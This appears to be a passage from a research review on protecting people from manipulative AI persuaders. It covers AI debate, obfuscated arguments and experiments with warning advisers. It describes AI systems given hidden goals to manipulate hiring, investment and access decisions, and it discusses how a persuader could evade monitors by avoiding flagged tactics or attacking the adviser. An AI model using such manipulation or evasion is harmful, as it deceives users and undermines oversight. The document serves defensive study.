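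But GPT-4o had help that Ruth's adviser would rarely get. It could read the persuader's secret instructions, and the people who had arranged the deception admitted it. The correction began within minutes, before participants had repeated the claims to friends or built other beliefs on them. Unlike Ruth, whom the persuader had convinced to ignore corrections, participants had no such resistance to overcome. In terms of the recovery model, the experiment measured recovery under nearly ideal conditions, and only immediately after the correction.

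The experiment can't separate the effect of the admission from that of the rebuttal, because everyone who received one also received the other. Disclosure alone can reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot was less persuasive when people saw its persuasive aim and exact instructions before talking to it. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI's success in reducing conspiracy beliefs depends on facts and evidence, and that telling people the AI intends to persuade them does not noticeably reduce that success. This suggests that honest speakers with good evidence may lose little by disclosing their aims, although the two papers studied different subjects and kinds of disclosure.

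Correcting people after they were misled also reduced their belief less than an honest conversation alone. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against a theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level of belief, about twice the drop among people who were misled and then corrected. The correcting AI's task was to rebut particular claims, so it may have left other reasons for believing the theory unaddressed.

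### What people say in public

Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. They did not publish anything.

Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share who would probably post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, the share who would post in its favor rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. The change was smaller with Gemini. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, the honest AI had about three times as much effect on what people would post as the misleading AI did. The difference remained among people whose private belief had not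 moved toward the AI's side.

This could slow the spread of manipulation, because people the persuader misleads would pass on less of it. The researchers suggest that people are careful about posting claims that might be false and damage their reputation. But people may also hesitate to post anything that others will ridicule, true or false. Since nearly all the theories were false and most conspiracy theories are embarrassing to defend, we can't tell from the experiment which motive was at work. If it was mainly embarrassment, people would also hesitate to share a correct but unpopular moral view, such as opposition to slavery in a society that accepts it.

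### Two opposing AI systems and one listener

In all these experiments, each person heard one side at a time. Milgrom and Roberts's result about opposed parties suggests that Ruth might do better with two AI systems that could answer each other. Few experiments have tested this with human listeners, and most of those come from research on using AI debate to help people supervise AI.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either one. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Every copy had reference sources to cite.

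People's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when two AI systems argued opposing sides, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single system. Among people with mainstream views, debate also reduced the share of sessions in which they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, from 22.9 to 8.6 percent. Skeptics improved under both arrangements, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

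The single adviser did badly only because it was wrong about half the time. The paper's detailed results imply that people were right in about 84 percent of sessions when the single adviser defended the truth, and in about 37 percent when it defended a falsehood. If *p* is the chance that Ruth's adviser is right, listening to it alone would give her the same accuracy as a debate when

84p + 37(1 − p) = 70, so p ≈ 0.70.

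If someone has good reason to think her AI adviser is right more than 70 percent of the time, she should listen to it alone. Below that, she is better off with the debate. The exact threshold applies only to this experiment, but the result shows that opposing AI systems offer protection to people who can't tell whom to trust. The drawback of a debate is that the listener always hears one side argue for something false.

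A later experiment found a similar pattern with less familiar subjects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several experiments on scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between a true statement and a false one. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while people who talked to a single AI showed no improvement.

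The improvement is statistically significant, but these people had started below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so some of them may only have lost confidence in a mistake. After the debate, 53 of the 92 people answered correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several readers' answers in a vote weighted by their confidence was more accurate, at 65.3 percent. Letting readers discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

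Earlier results were also mixed. Carro and colleagues review experiments in which short debates about a text did not help judges who couldn't read all of it, and others in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when only the debaters could see the source.

Ruth would also have to know that the two AIs were really opposed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI argued against the persuader. When the second AI was persuaded, people tended to be persuaded too. A persuader could exploit this by supplying its own opponent that gradually gives in.

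None of these experiments gave one side a much more capable model or trained a debater against the listener it had to convince. They show that opposition can help when the two sides are roughly equal, but a determined persuader would try to avoid an equal contest.

### Questions without a fact-check

The accuracy rule, the correction and the debates all relied on factual claims that someone could check, so they help less with the moral part of Ruth's question.

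In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI gave participants either four right answers or four wrong ones, then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were confident about. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the previously accurate AI succeeded 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without this feedback, participants were no better at resisting the AI that had been wrong every time. The accurate AI succeeded 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Ruth would never get this feedback on a purely moral question, so she could not learn from experience which of two AI systems to trust.

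Two copies of the same model may not be equal opponents on such questions either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they already favored. A debate about wild animals could tilt toward whatever view the model had picked up in training, even if both copies followed the same rules. Ruth could have the copies switch sides, or use models from different developers, but models trained on similar text may share leanings.

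An accuracy rule would also work differently on moral questions. When GPT-5.2 argued against a conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote, it was nearly always right to do so. If it switched sides on a moral question, it would decide the matter for Ruth, and she would not hear the strongest case for the view it rejected.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI persuasion without knowing the right answer. It compares how people's views change after talking to an AI with how views changed in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens discuss policy proposals in depth. If an AI moved people in a very different direction, that would be a reason to look for manipulation. But the citizens in the poll could have been mistaken, and an AI with a new and better argument would also move people in a different direction.

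## Experiments with AI advisers that warn people of manipulation

An AI adviser, unlike an accuracy rule, can work without the persuader's cooperation. In 2026 three research groups tested advisers with people who were talking to a manipulative AI, and the warnings helped in all three experiments. But only one group also tested its adviser on honest assistants, and another group's adviser already had information about which tricks the persuader was using.

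### Warnings during a decision

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions, each while talking to an AI. They hired one of two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, chose a bold or a cautious plan to present to a board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or to pick a fund that paid the AI a high fee. In the other two, it was honest.

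Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation. After each message from the first AI, the warden either sent the participant a private note or stayed silent. It could not block or edit anything, and could not see the first AI's private reasoning. In one note, it told an investor that the broker kept playing down expected returns, and advised sticking to the calculations.

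The AI with a hidden goal got its target decision 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent with it. The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model with no special training for the job.

The warden reduced the persuader's success by 45 points in the investment decision, 39 in the file decision and 38 in the board decision. The reduction in the hiring decision was only 19 points and could be due to chance. One explanation is that in the other decisions the warden could point to something definite, such as a request for a person's entire home directory when the task needed one folder. Choosing between two candidates means weighing their different strengths, which leaves less for an adviser to catch. Ruth's question about wild animals is more like the hiring decision.

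Personal information did not clearly help the persuader. In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, the persuader had the person's personality questionnaire scores and their answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. The effect on its success ranged from a 19-point drop in the hiring decision to a 20-point rise in the board decision, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, but much larger simulations found none either. This is mildly reassuring about strangers who buy Ruth's data, but it is weak evidence about an assistant that has talked to her every day for years.

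### Weak and strong advisers

In the simulations, AI models replaced the participants. Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios, including one in which an AI asked its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. To test how capable an adviser has to be, they took three models of different ability from each of seven model families. The strongest played the persuader, the weakest played the target, and each of the three played the adviser in turn.

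| Adviser | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the target) | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

Having an adviser mattered far more than how capable it was. The weak adviser, which was no more capable than the target it was protecting, cut the persuader's success by 21 points, and the strong one cut it by less than three points more. If this holds for people, Ruth needn't worry much when her adviser falls a few months behind the persuader's model. In another comparison, Gemma 3 4B was one of the two advisers that best combined stopping manipulation with leaving honest assistants alone. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so Ruth could use it without sending her conversations to another company.

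The content of the advice also seemed to matter. The persuader succeeded 23 points more often when the adviser could only give a fixed notice that the conversation was risky than when the adviser could explain what was wrong. Telling the target to watch for manipulation, with no adviser, worked fairly well, though several advisers did better.

But AI models are a poor substitute for people in these experiments, because they were harder to manipulate than the human participants and followed the adviser's warnings much more closely. A target that does whatever its adviser recommends makes even a weak adviser look effective, which could hide differences between advisers that would matter to a person who needs convincing.

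### Who detects the manipulation

The second group's adviser did not have to detect anything. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot secretly tried to move them toward a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk choices.

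About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also put a tag under each manipulative reply to label the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim behind it.

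People without DISARM moved 15.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. The researchers steered people toward subjects they had rated low, so some of this movement may only have been low ratings drifting back toward the middle. That drift would affect both groups about equally, so the true reduction may be somewhat larger than 78 percent.

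DISARM got its information from the persuading chatbot, which planned a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply. The interface displayed this plan. Smith and colleagues had also tried an independent AI classifier, but abandoned it after comparing its labels for 100 replies with those of two of the researchers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and the classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them.

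The 78 percent is therefore an estimate of what warnings could achieve with nearly perfect detection. A hostile persuader will not share its plans with Ruth's adviser. An AI company could use the method on its own models if it can read their reasoning and that reasoning accurately reflects their plans. The researchers had also told the chatbot to stop pressing when a participant resisted, and a more persistent chatbot might have recovered some of its influence.

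The third group, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), used a real detector, as Wachowiak and colleagues did. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media with GPT-4o. The researchers scripted 10 of its 28 messages to manipulate participants by flattering them, favoring a brand, claiming to have human memories, slipping in subjects they had not raised, or encouraging something harmful. For some participants, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified a message as manipulative. The system is a prototype for a browser extension.

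Among participants who saw warnings they could dismiss, the detector caught about 8.7 of the 10 scripted manipulations. It also gave about 4.1 warnings over the other 18 messages, so roughly one warning in three followed a message that was supposed to be harmless. When two of the researchers checked a sample of such messages, each found manipulation in only 2 percent of them, so most of the extra warnings were probably false alarms.

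The two researchers who checked this sample agreed with each other much more than those in the DISARM study did, scoring 0.78 on the same scale. The manipulation in this sample was probably cruder. A chatbot that claims to remember the smell of fresh bread is much easier to classify than one that gives Ruth a misleading selection of true facts.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

AI Watchdog divided its participants into five groups of 30 and measured how often they followed the suggestions that came with manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the ten manipulative messages.

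| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain warnings during the conversation produced a statistically significant reduction. In one decision, between two real hotels, the AI praised the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the unprotected participants chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who received plain warnings.

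Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the warnings that required a reply to work best, on the theory that writing makes people think. In this sample, those warnings did worse than the plain ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

People who received the plain warnings were no better at noticing manipulation. They flagged about as few messages as the unprotected group and reported no more manipulation afterwards, even though they each received about 13 warnings. Perhaps the interruption alone made them pause before agreeing. The researchers did not measure attention or effort, so this explanation is untested.

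DISARM's users did not become very combative either. They went along with the conversation in about 40 percent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent. They disputed its advice about six times as often as they challenged its motives. The people who went along most also moved furthest toward the chatbot's goal, but they may already have been easier to persuade.

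Flattery was especially hard to spot. AI Watchdog's participants followed the suggestion after 77 percent of flattering messages and flagged 4 percent of them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) similarly reports that participants rated the more sycophantic advisers, human and AI, as less manipulative. This is a good argument for an adviser that gives warnings without being asked, because Ruth is least likely to ask for help when the persuader is agreeing with her.

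The AI Watchdog figures probably overstate how much manipulation took place, because people would have accepted some of the suggestions from an honest assistant too, and there was no comparison group that talked to one. Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, but the paper doesn't report whether the warnings changed those choices.

### Warnings beforehand and AI labels

AI Watchdog's briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points. With 30 people in each group, the drop could have been chance, so the result doesn't show whether the briefings work.

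A much larger experiment suggests that warnings can work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. Reading it cut the AI's effect by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

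In the political experiments, one paragraph reduced the AI's influence by nearly as large a proportion as the warden, which cut the persuader's success by 54 percent. The comparison is rough because the political experiments measured opinions, while the warden experiment measured decisions with a right answer. The AI in the political experiments was also less persuasive to start with, and the paragraph prevented only about two points of movement on a 100-point scale.

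Still, the result exposes a weakness in the adviser experiments. Participants without an adviser in *LLM Wardens* and the DISARM study received no warning. Part of the adviser's benefit may have come from telling people that the AI might be manipulative, which a short written warning could also have done. A fairer test would give everyone the written warning and only some people the adviser.

In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which conclusion the AI would argue for. This made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. They found no significant drop in overall trust in AI, and take this as a sign that the warning did not make participants suspicious of everything. But asking people whether they trust AI in general is a poor way to predict how they would treat an honest chatbot, and neither experiment included an honest chatbot.

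A label that only identifies AI as the author gives much less protection. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about public policies. Some read that an expert AI had written the message, others read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages changed people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier experiments, whose results were mixed. In one, people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human.

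Ruth already knows that she is talking to an AI, so a label saying so would give her no new reason for doubt, but a warning about the AI's motives might. The disclosure that reduced persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* included the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal.

But disclosing a motive does not always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an AI was steering them toward sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect of this steering. Shoppers may have seen too many such labels to react to another one.

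### The cost to honest speakers

Of the three adviser experiments, only *LLM Wardens* measured how the warnings affected honest assistants. With the warden present, honest assistants led participants to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. The paper doesn't report a significance test for this difference. If the groups with and without a warden were about the same size, each had roughly 120 honest conversations, and the margin of error would be around ten points either way. The true drop could therefore be anywhere from about zero to about twice the reported figure.

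The false alarms were worst in the hiring and investment decisions. In hiring, the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the participant. In one case, it objected that the assistant had raised new doubts about a candidate just after the participant expressed a preference for that person. But an honest friend with doubts should also raise them at that point.

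The warden's other effects on honest conversations did less harm. In the file decision, participants who refused the assistant access to a folder usually offered a narrower alternative, such as pasting in the text it needed. In the board decision, the warden made participants more likely to choose the better plan.

In the DISARM study, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the warning was always right. A person who stopped believing anything the chatbot wrote would have counted as a success. Some people do seem to have become more dismissive in general. Participants with DISARM rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable than participants without it did, which was fair, but they also rated it as less capable, although both groups used the same model.

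### When an adviser is worth having

Whether Ruth should use an adviser like the warden depends on how often she meets manipulation. Suppose a share *q* of her conversations is manipulative. The warden prevents a bad decision in 35.0 percent of those conversations and spoils a good one in 8.6 percent of the others. If the two mistakes cost the same, the warden is worth having when

35.0q > 8.6(1 − q), so q > 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20 percent.

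If only 10 percent of her conversations were manipulative, she would be better off without the warden, because in 1,000 conversations it would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 77 good ones.

Being manipulated may well cost more than missing good advice. If it costs *k* times as much, the condition becomes

q > 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0k).

With *k* at 10, the warden is worth having when more than about 2.4 percent of conversations are manipulative. That threshold also depends on how much the warden really reduces honest assistants' success. In the simulations, advisers lowered the manipulative AI's success by 22.3 points and the honest one's by 14.8, a much worse tradeoff.

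| Figures used | Break-even if both mistakes cost the same | Break-even if manipulation costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 20% | 2.4% |
| Human participants, with twice the cost to honest assistants | 33% | 4.7% |
| Simulations | 40% | 6.2% |

The share of manipulative conversations in ordinary life depends on what counts as manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a test that found patterns such as flattery and brand favoritism in roughly half of conversations across 14 AI models. That is well above the 20 percent break-even, but a little flattery usually does little harm. If it harms Ruth a fifth as much as losing good advice does, the break-even rises to 55 percent, and the warden isn't worth having even if half of her conversations are manipulative. A deliberate attempt to change her values is presumably much rarer and much more harmful, so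 a warden could be worthwhile at a very low *q*.

In a long reflection, manipulation could do enormous harm if it leads to lock-in. But losing a good moral argument could be just as permanent, so Ruth can't assume that *k* is 10.

She could improve the trade-off by using the adviser selectively. If she turns it on for an unfamiliar chatbot with strong opinions and off for one that helps her find books, a larger share of the conversations it monitors will be manipulative. But she has to guess in advance which conversations are risky. AI Watchdog's participants flagged few manipulative messages, which suggests she can't count on noticing manipulation once a conversation has begun.

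### What the three experiments did not test

None of the three persuaders tried to beat the adviser. The persuader's general instructions in *LLM Wardens* don't mention a warden, GPT-4o followed a script in AI Watchdog, and the chatbot in the DISARM study supplied its own plans. The researchers told the warden to look for tactics such as false urgency, appeals to authority and guilt. A persuader with this information could avoid those tactics and rely on carefully selected facts, or it could mount an adaptive attack on the adviser itself. The finding that weak advisers do nearly as well as strong ones might not hold under such an attack.

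The experiments were also short. DISARM's participants sent between seven and ten messages, and the researchers measured their beliefs once, right after the conversation. In the recovery model's terms, all three experiments measured how often people are misled but not how often they recover. Ruth might remember the persuader's argument after she has forgotten the warning, or the warning might help her reconsider later.

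Warnings may lose their effect with repetition. Both Smith and colleagues and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people stopped reacting to warnings they saw repeatedly. Varying a warning's appearance can slow this down. AI Watchdog's detector falsely flagged about 23 percent of ordinary messages, so it would raise about six false alarms in an entirely honest conversation of 28 messages. After a month of this, Ruth might well start ignoring the warnings. If she ignored correct and mistaken warnings equally often, the break-even would stay the same, but the adviser would do less good and less harm.

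An adviser could also keep people in conversations they ought to leave. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns users of manipulation but gives them the impression that it is safe to continue. Closing the chat may often be the best response to a warning, but their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have done so.

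The biggest gap in this evidence, for Ruth's purposes, concerns questions of value. Every decision in *LLM Wardens* had a right answer that the researchers had fixed in advance. Orchinik and Rand came closer to her situation, because one of their questions was whether the country would have many fewer problems if there were more emphasis on traditional family ties. Their warnings reduced persuasion on political questions like this one. But the researchers note that such issues usually have reasonably good arguments on both sides, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their minds less ended up with better views.

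The warden's mistakes in the investment decision suggest how a similar adviser could interfere with Ruth's decision. The warden strengthened some participants' existing wish to avoid the worst possible result, and it treated an honest assistant's focus on the best average return as potential manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues could count this as an error because they had told participants to maximize their returns. Nobody has set a goal for Ruth, and she is still deciding, among other things, how much risk of disaster to accept for a better average outcome. An adviser that kept nudging her toward caution would be deciding that for her.

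## Whether a defensive AI can itself be fooled

An adviser has to read the persuader's messages to judge them, so the persuader can try to win over the adviser as well as Ruth. If it succeeds, the adviser will vouch for a bad argument, and Ruth could end up worse off than with no adviser. An argument checker works in fairly distinct steps, which makes it easier to see where this could happen.

### How an argument checker would work

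A checker would extract the claims in an argument, look up the factual ones, test whether each inference follows, search for relevant facts that the speaker left out, and report its confidence. Suppose the persuader gives Ruth this argument:

1. Most wild animals die within days of birth.
2. These deaths are painful.
3. So wild nature contains more suffering than happiness.
4. People ought to prevent great suffering if they can do so at a reasonable cost.
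5. So humanity ought to intervene in nature.

Even extracting the claims takes some interpretation. The persuader assumes that newborn animals of every kind can feel pain and that an intervention would work, but states neither. A checker that listed only the five sentences would miss these two claims, which are probably the weakest.

| Claim | What the checker can test | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
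| Most wild animals die within days of birth | Population studies | Very little |
| These deaths are painful | Evidence about pain in mammals and birds | Whether fish larvae and insects feel anything |
| Nature contains more suffering than happiness | Whether this follows from the claims before it (it doesn't) | How to weigh many short lives against fewer long ones |
| People ought to prevent great suffering | Whether the persuader applies the principle consistently | Whether the principle is right |
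| Humanity ought to intervene | Whether past interventions worked | How much risk to an ecosystem is acceptable |

A checker looking for omissions can always find another. It should tell Ruth that most of the dying animals are larvae and insects, since this bears directly on whether the deaths are painful. It could also mention that some people value wilderness for its own sake, or raise many other considerations, and each would sway her a little. To choose among them, the checker has to decide what is relevant to the question, and the persuader's framing may influence that decision.

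Researchers can test whether a checker's confidence on factual claims is well calibrated by seeing whether about 80 percent of the claims it rates 80 percent likely turn out to be true. Nobody can run this test on a moral claim such as "people ought to prevent great suffering," so a rating of 80 percent for that claim would look far more precise than it is.

Asking a defensive AI to state its confidence may make it easier to fool. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful posts, then tried to argue them out of their answers over several turns. Models that had to state their confidence gave in sooner, though the researchers had expected the opposite. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may react differently. A developer might avoid the problem by taking the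 confidence estimate from a separate copy of the model that never reads the persuader's messages.

### AI debate

A checker working alone may overlook a flaw that a rival AI would find, because the rival gains by finding it. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, proposes a training method based on this incentive. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making statements until a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The aim is to train systems to answer honestly, so that after training they can answer without a debate.

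The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every step of a false argument, while the opponent has to expose only one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A rival AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by citing the manual for some borrowed code, and the rival replies that the company runs a different version of that code. A human can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

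Debate could help Ruth with Dai's tree of philosophical arguments, which is far too large for her to read. If the critic picks the weakest claim in each round, Ruth follows a single path through the tree. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports the result stated in its title, which is what the proposal predicts. But the critic has to know which path leads to the error.

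### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the questions were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics. Barnes and Christiano found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but they had no fix for one: a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

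Suppose a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument in which one step is false. The honest debater knows the answer is wrong because she has solved the problem another way, but every step looks fine to her. If she picks one at random to challenge, she has a 1 percent chance of finding the error. Questioning her opponent won't help if he doesn't know where the error is either.

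The judge can't simply reject every long argument that nobody can fully check, because a correct argument of 100 steps would look the same. So the judge either accepts some false arguments or rejects some true ones. Debaters can't always avoid this problem by being brief. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach its answer by a short computation, even when an argument that a human could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

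A moral argument can work the same way. The persuader might begin with a drowning dog, which Ruth would certainly save, and lead her through 100 slightly different animals to a fish larva. Each animal is so similar to the last that she can't say where her duty ends. If she is 99 percent sure of each step and her errors are independent, she should be only about 37 percent sure of the whole chain (0.99¹⁰⁰). But people rarely do this multiplication, and a persuader would not encourage it.

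Ruth is worse off than the physicist in one respect. An experiment can show that an answer in physics is wrong even if nobody can find the faulty step. Ruth has no such test, and a larva's death may really matter, so she can't tell whether the chain contains an error.

It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would cause trouble in practice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* left this question to future work on harder problems. The human experiments with AI debate on COVID-19 claims lasted only three rounds, so neither side had much room to build a long chain of argument.

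### Prover-estimator debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to require debaters to give their whole argument in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that under such rules an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a liar with vastly more. But the debaters must write out an argument complete enough to answer every plausible objection. Ruth would lose the main benefit of debate, which is not having to deal with the full argument.

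Prover-estimator debate still follows a single path but changes who has to find the flaw. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that smaller claim until the dispute is simple enough for a human to judge. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it.

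Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover with about the same amount of computing. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

The protection also restricts honest speakers. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The chain of 100 animals is unstable because if the estimator lowers each step from 99 to 98 percent, the probability of the whole chain falls from about 37 to 13 percent. The same change would hardly affect the conclusion of an argument from 100 independent observations if only most of them had to be right.

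Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust unstable arguments anyway when the claims are fuzzy. This is sensible advice for Ruth and would protect her from the chain of animals. But some long philosophical arguments are presumably correct, and people making them would lose unless they found a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

The theorem also covers less than a long reflection needs. It applies mainly to questions that have a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no, and there may be no such proof for or against intervening in nature. It also assumes that human judgments about the simplest claims are correct. If the persuader has already changed Ruth's sense of whether a larva's death is bad, the debate will build on that changed judgment.

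### Gullible and stubborn models

In AI debate, models argue against each other, but a defensive AI also has to respond well to the arguments it receives. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured two ways models fail at this, gullibility (giving up a right answer when someone argues against it) and stubbornness (keeping a wrong answer when someone corrects it).

The DuET-PD test uses 2,246 multiple-choice questions about academic and professional knowledge and about safety, such as how to avoid spreading misinformation. Half of the questions are reserved for training. If a model answered a question correctly, the researchers gave it up to three misleading appeals, and if it answered wrongly, they gave it up to three corrections. They asked the question again after each appeal or correction.

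On the knowledge questions, nine models abandoned an average of 79 percent of their right answers and corrected 93 percent of their wrong ones. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model should give up easily. GPT-4o resisted best, but it still abandoned 51 percent of its right answers. On the safety questions, it abandoned only 12 percent but accepted just 26 percent of the corrections.

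The seven open-weight models abandoned 76 percent of their right answers when the researchers simply repeated a wrong one, and adding reasons or expert opinions did not increase that share. The two OpenAI models abandoned 32 percent after repetition and 41 percent after an appeal to evidence. This suggests that capable models pay more attention to the content of an argument, which also gives a skilled persuader more ways to mislead them.

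Training can make a model less gullible, but it can easily make it stubborn too. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, in two ways. The first rewarded it only for resisting misleading appeals, and the second also rewarded it for accepting corrections.

| Training | Right answers abandoned (knowledge) | Wrong answers corrected (knowledge) | Right answers abandoned (safety) | Wrong answers corrected (safety) |
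|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Resistance only | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Training only for resistance produced a model that almost nobody could persuade of anything. Balanced training worked well on safety questions but much less well on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up about three quarters of its right answers.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had found the same problem a year earlier in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had small models argue about trivia and used the conversations to train larger ones. When they trained Llama 3.1 70B only to resist persuasion, the share of valid corrections it accepted fell from 61.5 to 13.7 percent. When they trained it on balanced examples of resisting and accepting persuasion, it accepted 68.7 percent and kept its right answers in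 80.4 percent of cases instead of 54.5.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a smaller model with balanced training decided mostly by comparing how plausible it found the two answers. How confident the other speaker sounded made no clear difference. Comparing plausibility is a good rule for trivia, because a model often finds the right answer plausible even when it failed to produce it. On Ruth's question, though, the model's sense of what is plausible comes from the moral views in its training text. A persuader could exploit these views where they are mistaken, and balanced training would do little to stop it.

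### Persuasive skill and vigilance

*AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) tested whether models that are good at persuading are also good at recognizing persuasion, by having eight models play 280 games against each other. In each game, one model played a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and the other played a consumer who had just won $100 and wanted to keep it. They talked for up to ten turns.

Of the eight models, DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader but ranked fifth at resisting persuasion, while GPT-5.2 was best at resisting and ranked fifth at persuading. The correlation between the two skills was 0.33. With so few models, that correlation could be due to chance, or the true one could be much stronger. It is therefore safest for a developer to measure resistance directly.

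Every model scored higher at resisting than at persuading, which Sakhawat and Sadab describe as a defensive advantage. But a model could have scored perfectly at resisting by refusing everyone, because the consumer kept the money by doing nothing. The games included no honest fundraiser the consumer should have supported.

Consumer models that asked for proof tended to keep more of their money, while those that flatly refused tended to lose slightly more. Models may have refused openly only when already under pressure, so this doesn't show that refusing is a bad defense. A consumer that had given nothing by the fifth turn had less than a 4 percent chance of giving anything later, so persistence within one conversation seems to have achieved little.

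In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models 24 tasks, such as avoiding shopping scams and deciding whether to accept changes to a program, and sent them good or bad advice along the way. Bad advice lowered the models' success rate by 40.6 percentage points, while good advice raised it by 19.9.

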